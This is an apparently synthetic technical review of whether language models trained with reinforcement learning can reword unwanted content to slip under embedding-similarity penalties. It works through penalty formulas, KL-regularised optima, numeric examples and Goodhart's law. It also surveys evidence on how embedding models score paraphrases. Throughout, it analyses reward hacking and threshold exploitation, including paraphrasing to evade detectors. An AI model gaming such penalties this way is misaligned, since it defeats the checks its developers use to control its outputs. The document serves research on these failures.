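# Whether language models can learn to paraphrase around embedding-similarity penalties

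## What a similarity penalty is and what counts as paraphrasing around it

A similarity penalty reduces a language model's reward during training when its output is too close in meaning to text the developers want it to avoid. A separate embedding model usually measures this closeness by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers have tried such penalties to discourage models from reciting memorised training data or repeating themselves, and closely related methods to discourage them from talking about particular people.

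All of them share a weakness in principle. Closeness between lists of numbers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about, and a model could lower the similarity score by conveying the same unwanted content in different words. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model improves a proxy score without achieving the purpose behind it. In its most common form, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a model amplifies surface traits that go along with high scores but do not cause real success. Paraphrasing around a penalty would instead remove surface traits that go along with high penalties. This is hard to detect because the similarity score also falls when the penalty works as intended.

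### The formula

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output. The policy writes outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. To do this, a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and measures how far each one's reward is above or below the group's average, as described in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The policy gets no information about why an output scored badly. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) also stresses that training can't reinforce an output the policy never produces. The policy therefore has to produce a rewording by chance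 at least occasionally before training can make it more probable.

An embedding is the list of numbers that an embedding model assigns to a text. The small embedding model in *RLNVR* (2025), a system that scores short posts, assigns 384 numbers to each text. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which treats them as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them, so arrows pointing in the same direction score 1. If embeddings had only three numbers, the text to avoid might have the embedding (1, 2, 2) and an output (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. Each arrow has length 3, the square root of the sum of its squares, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Another output, with the embedding (2, −1, 2), would score 4 / 9, or about 0.44.

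The penalised reward is then:

R(y) = r(y) − λ·max(0, cos(e(y), e(b)) − τ)

Here y is the policy's output, and r(y) is the reward it would earn without the penalty, for example for being helpful or correct. The text to avoid is b, and e(y) and e(b) are the embeddings of y and b. The penalty begins at the similarity threshold τ (tau), and the "max(0, …)" makes the deduction zero below it. The weight λ (lambda) sets how steeply the deduction grows above the threshold. Training tries to raise R(y). With r(y) = 1, τ = 0.7 and λ = 4, the output that scored 0.89 loses about 0.76 and keeps 0.24, while the one that scored 0.44 loses nothing. The formula has no term for whether the content of b is gone, so a faithful restatement of b that scores below 0.7 receives no penalty, just like a sentence about the weather that scores below 0.7.

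The closest published formula rewards similarity instead of penalising it. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) teaches a model Tibetan with a reward that is zero for a cosine up to τ and rises steadily above it. When there are many texts to avoid, a designer can penalise the average similarity to all of them or the similarity to the closest one. Under an average, the policy can duplicate one forbidden text with little penalty if it stays far from the others. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) computes both quantities. *Emotion-o1* (2025) penalises repetition within a single response by the proportion of sentence pairs above a threshold, so a pair just over the threshold adds as much to the penalty as a verbatim repeat.

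Most training of this kind also includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without it, a policy may exploit errors in the learned reward. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the penalty is roughly a weight β times the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. If training raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 and β is 0.2, the penalty for that token is about 0.46. The policy settles where the added penalty would outweigh any further gain in reward. The KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish, because the starting model gives it a low probability. It discourages paraphrase less, because the starting model may already give an ordinary rewording a fair probability.

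### Where designers use such penalties

Memorised text is the plainest case. Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, gave language models 50 tokens from a document in their training data and rewarded them for continuing differently from the original. The paper tried two similarity measures. SacreBLEU, a standard implementation of a machine-translation score, compares only wording, counting the short word sequences that two texts share to give a score from 0 to 100. In Kassem's example, a sentence giving a woman's name, address and telephone number still scores 84.92 against the original after "bob street" is changed to "queen street". BERTScore captures meaning to some degree. It takes a contextual embedding of each token, which depends on the surrounding sentence, matches each token to the most similar one in the other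 text, and averages the similarities. It can therefore match "doctor" with "physician", which SacreBLEU counts as different words.

Similarity penalties are also used to discourage repetition. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained one model to write prompts that provoke toxic replies from another. Without a penalty, such a model finds a few prompts that work and repeats them. They therefore penalised both word overlap and cosine similarity with everything the model had written earlier in training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) makes the same comparison between new attacks and a pool of earlier successful ones. In *ExTra* (2026), where the task is to solve problems, an answer gets a novelty bonus only if it is correct.

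The third target is named content, and the published penalties for it mostly do not use embeddings to assess the output. They come from unlearning, which tries to make a trained model stop revealing particular knowledge. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward that drops to zero if any forbidden term appears, one that decays with the number of such terms, and one that uses embeddings to weight each term by its closeness to the main target. For Stephen King, the titles of his best-known books therefore count for more. But the reward still depends only on surface matches between the output and the list of terms, so a description of *The Shining* that used none of them would not be penalised. An embedding model could, at least in principle, recognise that description, so results from such rewards bear on embedding penalties only by analogy.

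Unlike these measures, a classifier takes a single text and returns the probability that it belongs to some class, such as toxic or machine-written. It learns the class from labelled examples. Hong and colleagues use embeddings to score how new a prompt is and a hate-speech classifier to score the reply, which counts as toxic if its probability exceeds a threshold. The difference between the two tools affects what counts as evasion. A detector of AI-written text classifies a text by its origin, whatever the text says, so a paraphrase that fully preserves the meaning may defeat it. Li and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a classifier on human judgements of whether two responses mean the same thing, then using its output for each pair in place of a distance between embeddings.

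Thresholds are hard to compare across classifiers because 0.5 may be lenient in one and strict in another. Studies of detectors therefore often report the detection rate at 1% false positives. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of non-target texts, such as human essays, and then reports the share of target texts it flags.

### Three ways to lower the penalty

Suppose b is the sentence "Alice Green lives at 187 Bob Street". A policy can lower its penalty by changing the content, which is usually what the designer wanted. For example, it can talk about something else or give no address. It can also keep the content and reword it, as in "Number 187 on Bob Street is Alice Green's home", or produce degenerate text, such as a row of question marks.

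Paraphrasing a text and changing its meaning are easy to confuse, even for people who study them. Kassem describes the aim as teaching the model to paraphrase Alice's address, but the example of a successful paraphrase, "12 red street", is a different address. It protects Alice without being a paraphrase. Kassem also reports that, as training went on, the model first repeated the memorised text in capitals or lower case, then altered single words and numbers, and later rephrased or replaced whole phrases. With too much training, it produced question marks or repeated one word many times. Kassem measured dissimilarity with SacreBLEU and fluency with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the original model. Neither metric can distinguish a reworded address from a false one.

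Rewording is also not always a failure. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages over the passages themselves, to reduce verbatim copying. The share of test passages from books that Llama 3.1 8B would largely reproduce fell from 15.6% to 1.6%. A faithful paraphrase may be good enough for a publisher worried about copied prose, but it would be useless to Alice Green.

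Degenerate text can be fluent. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing sentences that its source passages supported. The model responded by copying the passages, and the copied share of its words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Adding a penalty on verbatim overlap cut that share to 11.8%, but the model then declined 64.5% of questions, up from 6.1% before any training, and 67.4% of its sentences were empty ones such as "The song was released." These sentences lower the penalty because they contain almost no information, so a study that measured only overlap would have recorded a success.

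### Two errors, and why only one permits paraphrase

An embedding model can go wrong in two directions.

| | Scored as similar | Scored as dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Correct | Missed paraphrase |
| Different meaning | Missed change of meaning | Correct |

To paraphrase around a penalty, a policy needs a missed paraphrase, which is a reworded text that means the same as b but scores below the threshold. If no such text existed, the policy could avoid the penalty only by dropping the content or writing nonsense. How often real embedding models miss paraphrases varies with the model and the kind of text.

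An embedding model that misses a change of meaning does not help the policy avoid the penalty here. Suppose b, the text the penalty compares outputs with, is "The drug is safe for children" and the output is "The drug is not safe for children". If the embedding model scores the two as near neighbours, the policy is penalised for a sentence the developers may well want. The policy then produces less harmless text and may stop writing about the subject altogether.

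Lowering the threshold τ extends the penalty to more distant rewordings of b, but also to more sentences that merely share its topic. If τ is too high, a paraphrase can escape the penalty even when the embedding model ranks it above every unrelated sentence.

When designers instead reward similarity to preserve meaning, the exploitable error is a missed change of meaning, because the policy can alter the content and keep the reward. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), for example, a small model earns reward based on the cosine similarity between its output and a larger model's. Similarity rewards partly restrain semantic drift, the gradual loss or change of intended meaning over training. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite web pages, reports an average BERTScore of 0.75 against the original pages with BERTScore in the reward and 0.56 without it. But the gap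 alone doesn't show how much meaning survived, because the first model was trained to raise that score.

Similarity rewards also fail in ways largely unrelated to either error. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for the share of human criticisms that its critiques covered, and it learned to write too many critiques. Zhang and colleagues had to add a check on the script of each output because their multilingual embedding model could give good scores to text that mixed languages.

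### What would count as direct evidence

A study shows directly that a policy has learned to paraphrase around a similarity penalty if it establishes four things:

1. The penalised similarity score falls during training.
2. A measure that played no part in training finds that the reworded outputs keep the meaning.
3. The penalised content persists, so that the policy still conveys it at something like the old rate on prompts outside the training set.
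4. A control policy, trained in the same way with λ set to zero, does not show the same shift in wording.

The second and third conditions are separate because the second concerns pairs of texts and the third concerns frequency. A policy might restate b perfectly in two outputs out of a hundred and drop the subject in the rest. The control matters because reinforcement learning changes a model's style for many reasons. If the wording drifts just as far without the penalty, the drift is not evidence of the penalty's effect.

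Researchers often test the second condition with an entailment check, which tests whether each of two texts follows from the other. "Alice lives on Bob Street" follows from "Alice lives at 187 Bob Street", but not the other way round, so the pair does not count as equivalent. The check must be independent of the reward, because a policy may have adapted to whatever model scored it during training. Pham and colleagues judge their trained model with checkers that they kept out of training. Their test is related but runs in one direction only, and checks whether the source passages support a sentence.

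Balbastre and colleagues come fairly close to showing the full pattern, though they used a list of forbidden terms instead of embeddings. They trained models to stop revealing facts about ten people, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx, and gave zero reward to any answer that contained a listed term. A separate language model then judged whether each answer to a set of held-out questions named the person and whether it revealed information specific to that person. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the median share of answers across the ten people was 1.00 on both measures before this training. Afterwards, the medians were 0.35 for naming the person and 0.50 for revealing the information. Some answers therefore seem to have revealed the facts without the name, although the exact share can't be calculated from the two medians. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained with the same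 reward, refused or avoided the subject in 98% of its answers.

The controls in that study were the untrained model and a version that had received only preparatory fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version still revealed the information in about 98% of answers, so the later reinforcement learning clearly made a difference. A run of the same length without the penalty would have better tested whether penalizing the forbidden terms caused that difference.

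Few studies cover all four parts, and different kinds of work address different ones. Theory can show which outputs a given reward favours under stated assumptions about the scorer's errors, but it cannot show whether a particular embedding model makes those errors or whether training will find them. Controlled training experiments can establish cause, but only for the models and penalties tested. Observation of systems in use can show that people or models reword things under real filters, at a scale no laboratory matches, but there is rarely an unfiltered version of the same system for comparison.

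## What the theory of optimisation predicts

If the objective also includes a KL penalty, the best possible policy for a reward with a similarity penalty can be calculated from the rewards and the starting model's probabilities. The calculation shows when paraphrasing beats dropping the content, and that a heavier similarity penalty can make paraphrasing more common.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

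For a given prompt, let π0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an output y, and π(y) the probability under the trained policy. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, which β turns into a cost. The probabilities must also add up to 1, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that condition in the standard way, by adding a term c·(Σ π(y) − 1) and setting the derivative for each output to zero:

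R(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π0(y) + R(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each starting probability by exp(R(y)/β), then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. It is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

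The total cancels when two outputs are compared, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, points out. Their relative odds depend only on their starting odds and the gap between their rewards. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.5 in reward multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. If two outputs earn the same reward, their relative odds don't change. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to explain why trained models lose variety.

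### A worked example

Suppose the starting model gives one of four outputs to a prompt. Three convey the content the designer wants to discourage, one in the original wording, one in a light paraphrase and one in a heavy paraphrase. The fourth has different content and does the task less well, so it earns a reward of 0.5 before any penalty, while the other three earn 1. The penalty is the one defined earlier, with τ = 0.80 and β = 0.1.

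With λ = 10, the original wording exceeds the threshold by 0.12, so its penalty is 1.2 and its reward is −0.2. Multiplying its starting probability of 0.90 by exp(−2) gives 0.12. The light paraphrase has a penalty of 0.4, and 0.07 × exp(6) gives 28.2. The heavy paraphrase has a similarity of 0.79 and no penalty, and 0.01 × exp(10) gives 220.3. For different content, 0.02 × exp(5) gives 3.0. Dividing each result by their sum, 251.6, gives the probabilities in the λ = 10 column below.

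| Output | Similarity | Start | No penalty | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 20, no heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.92 | 90% | 91.8% | 0.05% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Light paraphrase | 0.84 | 7% | 7.1% | 11.2% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 0.79 | 1% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 98.4% | – |
| Different content | 0.40 | 2% | 0.01% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 85.2% |

The heavy paraphrase grows from 1% of outputs to about 88%. The share of outputs that convey the unwanted content rises slightly, from 98% to 98.8%, but average similarity falls from 0.90 to 0.79, so a designer watching only similarity would think the penalty had worked.

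Doubling λ makes this worse. The extra deduction applies only to outputs above the threshold, so outputs shift from the light paraphrase to the heavy one, which reaches 98%. If the embedding model had given the heavy paraphrase a high similarity score, or if the starting model never produced it, the same λ would have moved 85% of outputs to different content. The penalty must also be large enough. At λ = 10 with no heavy paraphrase, 90% of outputs are the light paraphrase, because a deduction of 0.4 is smaller than the loss of half the task reward.

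The outcome therefore depends on whether a low-scoring paraphrase exists and whether training can find it. The heavy paraphrase beats different content as long as its starting probability is above 0.02/148, or about 1 in 7,400. A policy that samples eight outputs per visit to the prompt would produce a paraphrase that rare about once in 900 visits, so a short run could easily miss it. But real texts have many rewordings, and the probabilities of all those with the same reward add up. A thousand wordings, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, add up to the 1% in the example.

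If rewording made the answer so clumsy that its task reward fell below about 0.57, an answer with different content would score higher overall.

### How closely training follows the formula

The formula describes where training would end, and the early steps can look different. At the start, each output's probability changes in proportion to π0(y) times the gap between its reward and the average reward. In the example with λ = 10, the light paraphrase gains probability more than four times as fast as the heavy one because the policy produces it more often. Raising β to 0.25 roughly approximates a policy partway through training: 41% light paraphrase, 29% heavy paraphrase, 22% original wording and 8% different content. Kassem's models changed in a similar order, altering capitals and single words before they rephrased whole passages.

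Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of early forecast in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on human preferences scores the outputs. The researchers edited reward models to raise or lower the value of features such as headers and lists, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy 54 times. Before each run, they calculated how strongly each feature varied with the change in reward across different answers to the same prompt. This forecast was right about the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent sign, and it explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, lists and length after 200 steps.

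The formula was less accurate about where the policies settled. After a rise in the value of formatting, they levelled off early, as if β were 0.003 to 0.007 higher, which is a large difference because β was only 0.0025 to 0.01 in these runs. The team also forecast which edits would most widen the gap between the reward model's score and that of stronger judges. The forecast ranking was nearly perfect after 20 to 30 steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed, except when the whole reward model was replaced with a better one. A designer who tests a similarity penalty in a short pilot could therefore pick the wrong version.

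Many training programs don't optimise the stated objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that adding the KL term to the loss, as GRPO does, gives a biased estimate of the direction the policy should move. In one variant the KL term cancels out on average, so training should behave much as if it had no KL penalty.

Other programs periodically replace the starting model in the KL term with the current policy. Repeating the optimisation k times with these resets has the same endpoint as dividing β by k, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In the example, two rounds would raise the heavy paraphrase from 88% to 99.8%. In the paper's experiments, resets worked better than the formula suggests, giving a better true reward than a lower β did.

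### Threshold exploitation

Because the penalty is zero below τ, a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.60 gets no more reward than one at 0.79. If the starting model is ten times as likely to produce the one at 0.79, the trained policy is too. Close rewordings are probably more common than distant ones, and if so, outputs will cluster just below the threshold. This is called threshold exploitation, and it happens when a limit keeps a policy from gaining more reward, so the policy ends up only just within the limit. The same happens when the limit is a minimum. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a paraphraser to keep an average similarity of at least 0.85, and it ended at 0.857 (*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*).

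Designers tend to set the threshold where the score stops separating texts with the same meaning from texts with different meanings, so threshold exploitation pushes outputs into the range where the score is least informative. Lowering τ helps only if no paraphrase scores below the new threshold. With τ = 0.70 and λ = 10, the heavy paraphrase in the example incurs a penalty of 0.9, and different content ends up with 99% of the probability. Another paraphrase with a similarity score of 0.69, the same task reward and a starting probability of 1% would undo that.

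### Hard cut-offs, linear penalties and adjustable multipliers

A designer could instead give zero reward to every output above the threshold. In the example, the heavy paraphrase then gets 98% of the probability. A hard cut-off treats similarities of 0.81 and 0.99 alike, so the policy gets no reward for moving partway towards the threshold and has to reach a wording below it by chance, in one jump. A sloped penalty rewards partial steps, which makes learning easier and may also lead the policy to an evasive wording it would otherwise never have tried.

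A purely linear penalty has no threshold and subtracts λ times the similarity. In the example, the original wording keeps 81% of the outputs at λ = 1. At λ = 2, different content takes 76% and the heavy paraphrase only 2%. No value of λ makes the heavy paraphrase the most common output, because different content is so much less similar that it overtakes the original wording first. The drawback is that the policy's reward keeps increasing as it lowers the similarity further. At λ = 10, gibberish with no task reward and a similarity of 0.10 would score −1, against −3.5 for different content. With β = 0.1, gibberish would then be more common than different content unless the starting model made it about 70 billion times less likely.

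Choosing λ is awkward in any case, because it sets the trade-off between similarity and the rest of the objective but doesn't fix the final similarity. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should state firm requirements as constraints and let training adjust the multiplier. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. In their demonstration, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but the adjustable multiplier did across a wide range of settings. Their criticism excludes penalties that apply only to violations, such as the thresholded one here.

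*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this method to language models, using one learned model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and alternating between updates to the multiplier and the policy. Its limit applies to average harm, so individual outputs can exceed it. If the constraint in the example were an average similarity of at most 0.80, the multiplier would settle near 1.5, and the policy would use the original wording 60% of the time, offset by different content 20% of the time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

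Limiting the average excess above 0.80 would fix that particular problem, since a very dissimilar output could no longer offset a similar one. But with the limit set at 0.0045, the multiplier is about 10 and the heavy paraphrase returns to 88%. Adjusting the multiplier can find the right penalty strength for a given similarity score, but it can't correct flaws in the score itself.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimised rewards

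Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised policies against the proxies. As the policies were optimised, the gold reward first rose and later fell.

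If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

gold gain = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and by the time d is e times larger, about 2.7 times, the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller b and held up for longer. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise noticeably more. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early: it did not buy a better gold reward at a given distance, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

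Gao and colleagues sorted the causes using four variants of Goodhart's law, and these carry over fairly well to similarity scores:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the true value plus random noise. Some of the optimisation is wasted on noise, but under their assumptions the true value keeps rising, only more slowly than the proxy.
- Extremal: the policy reaches outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, where the two scores come apart. Gao and colleagues thought this caused most of the decline they saw.
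- Causal: the proxy tracks a feature that merely goes along with what matters. Shared wording goes along with shared meaning, so changing the wording can lower a similarity score and leave the meaning alone.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The team thought its 2022 models too weak for this and warned that the curves might fail for stronger ones.

Paraphrasing around a penalty is mostly an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, though the extremal variant also contributes when the rewording is unusual enough. If the embedding model consistently scored one style of rewording too low, that would be a much bigger problem than random error, because the language model can learn to use that style during training.

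Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proved, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, that in a simplified model the gain attainable by optimising against a proxy grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. They then trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a judge with 70 billion parameters. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels were free of noise, though a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. Taken at face value, the square-root rule means that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on gain by only about 40%.

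A designer who knows the proxy value at which the gold score peaks can stop optimising there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a constrained method from 2023 that trains until the proxy reaches that value and then holds it there. But finding the peak requires a gold score, which for a similarity penalty would have to be an independent measure of whether the content remains after paraphrasing.

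*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not fix the worst case in this literature, a reward whose errors are occasionally enormous. A similarity penalty alone can't produce such errors, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1. A missed paraphrase can avoid a penalty of at most λ·(1 − τ), which is 2 in the example with λ = 10.

### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

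*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on outputs of a base policy, which here is the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition excludes rewards unrelated to the goal, so not every fall in true reward counts as hacking. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short journeys. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but optimising speed taught the automated cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers stuck.

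The worked example meets the definition of reward hacking if the designer's true reward deducts 1.2 from any output that conveys the unwanted content, whatever the wording. Under the starting model, the penalised reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.35. Under the policy trained with λ = 10, the correlation is −0.36, because the heavy paraphrase now scores higher than different content. The average true reward falls from −0.186 to −0.192, so the example only just qualifies. A policy that paraphrased 95% of the time and changed the subject the other 5% would have a higher average true reward than the starting model, so it would not meet the definition, even though the similarity penalty would have failed at its main purpose.

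Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain. If ρ is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π0(y) − 1 over the trained policy's outputs. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. In the example the proxy gain is 4.3 and the square root is 8.1, so the bound does not guarantee that the true reward improved.

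One argument for penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL is that it penalises outputs that were originally rare more heavily as they become common. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π0(y), the ratio of an output's new probability to its original one, while chi-squared grows with the average of the ratio itself. For an output that becomes a million times more likely, the value being averaged is about 14 under KL and a million under chi-squared. In a language-model experiment, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with neither penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so the experiment clearly shows only that either penalty is far better than none.

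Similarity penalties pose a further problem, because the content the designer wants may be as rare at the start as the evasive paraphrase. With a chi-squared penalty of weight 0.1 in place of the KL penalty, the example ends with 53% original wording, 32% light paraphrase, 8% different content and 7% heavy paraphrase. This mix has a higher true reward than the starting model, but a KL penalty with β = 0.5 gives a broadly similar one. Both penalties work by keeping the policy near its starting behaviour, and they do not distinguish a new wording from a new subject.

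### What the results assume

The similarities and starting probabilities in the worked example are invented, and its result depends on a faithful paraphrase scoring 0.79, just below the threshold of 0.80. The formula also treats outputs as separate items, but a neural network that learns one rewording may apply it to many other texts. Evasion could therefore spread faster than the odds for any single sentence suggest.

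The scaling curves also depend on their setup. In both studies the proxy learned from the gold model's judgements, so more data brought the two closer. An embedding model usually learns from other data for other purposes, and a similarity penalty has no equivalent of the number of comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' rule. Their proof also assumes that true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, and their experiments selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers without training a policy. The peak for a reward model therefore cannot be used to estimate how much training a similarity penalty can withstand.

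A falling gold reward also doesn't show what went wrong, because rewording the same content, changing its meaning and writing gibberish could all lower it. Researchers can get some of the missing information fairly easily, without reinforcement learning, by measuring how an embedding model scores faithful rewordings and how often a language model writes one that scores below a given threshold.

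## How well embedding models recognise paraphrases when nothing is trained against them

Embedding models usually score ordinary paraphrases well above unrelated text, so light rewording would often fail to avoid a similarity penalty. They do worse on heavy rewording, and a faithful rewrite that shares few words with the original can score below a near copy with the opposite meaning. The share of paraphrases that fall below a given threshold varies widely between embedding models.

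### How training brings paraphrases together

Most sentence-embedding models learn by contrast. Each training example has a text q, a text d⁺ that belongs close to it, such as a paraphrase, and several texts d⁻ that do not. Training tries to minimise a loss, which *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) writes as:

loss = −log [ exp(α·s(q, d⁺)) / (exp(α·s(q, d⁺)) + Σ exp(α·s(q, d⁻))) ]

Here s is the similarity, usually the cosine, and α is a scale factor. The loss is near zero when d⁺ scores well above every d⁻. If many of the training pairs are rewordings, the model has to learn to give a text and its rewordings similar embeddings, so rewording b should be a poor way to avoid a penalty on similarity to b.

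But the loss depends only on the differences between similarity scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine what a score of 0.8 means. The model also learns only the distinctions it needs to tell d⁺ from the d⁻ texts. If the d⁻ texts are about other subjects, the model can rule them out by topic alone and need not learn to separate a sentence from its negation.

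### One threshold, six embedding models

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six widely used embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. All six ordered the pairs much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But a cosine near 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of about 3.8 for one model and below 1 for another.

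People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 4 or more, which makes them close paraphrases. Combining that figure with the share of pairs each model scored at 0.8 or above, and the share of those that were close paraphrases, gives both error rates:

| Embedding model | Close paraphrases scored below 0.8 | Other pairs scored 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 48% | 6% |
| all-MiniLM | 30% | 13% |
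| paraphrase-mpnet-base | 28% | 11% |
| bge-base | 11% | 26% |
| e5-base | under 1% | 77% |
| gte-base | under 1% | 79% |

A penalty with a similarity threshold of 0.8 would miss almost half of the close paraphrases if it used all-mpnet-base, before any training against it. If it used gte-base, it would miss almost none of them but would also apply to most of the looser pairs.

The value of α, which is 100 for e5-base, partly explains the high scores. If a paraphrase scores 0.85 and a single unrelated text scores 0.80, the loss is already only 0.007, so training does little to lower the unrelated text's score further.

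Tacheny then fitted a curve for each model that converts its cosines to the human scale. With a threshold of 0.8 on the converted score, between 79% and 86% of the accepted pairs were close paraphrases, depending on the model. The conversion makes thresholds comparable across models, but it doesn't change how a model ranks pairs, so a paraphrase that ranked below a non-paraphrase still does. The converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters followed different instructions.

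### Whether cosine similarity is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) went further in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showing that cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary scaling of the embeddings. They studied recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching numbers in their two embeddings and adding the results. If one number in every item's embedding is tripled and the matching number in every user's is divided by three, the predictions stay the same but the angles between items can change. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but after the first number is tripled they are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Under one common training objective, nothing determines which scaling the system ends up with, and one permissible choice gives every pair of different items a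 cosine of 0.

The proof covers linear models trained on unnormalised dot products. Steck and colleagues also showed that the cosines are unique under a second common objective. They expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not test any. One of their remedies was to train on cosine similarity directly.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that sentence-embedding models generally already scale each embedding to length 1 inside the loss, so stretching one dimension would change the loss. He accepts that the warning still holds for models normalised only after training. His argument rules out one source of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that the cosine tracks meaning.

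### Heavy rewording

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured how much embedding-similarity scores depend on shared wording. He calculated overlap as the number of distinct words two texts have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, so the overlap stays at about 0.72, while a faithful rewrite from scratch has an overlap of about 0.06. Frias compared the two kinds of edit for 20 original texts under nine configurations of seven embedding models. In all 180 cases, the faithful rewrite moved the embedding further, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

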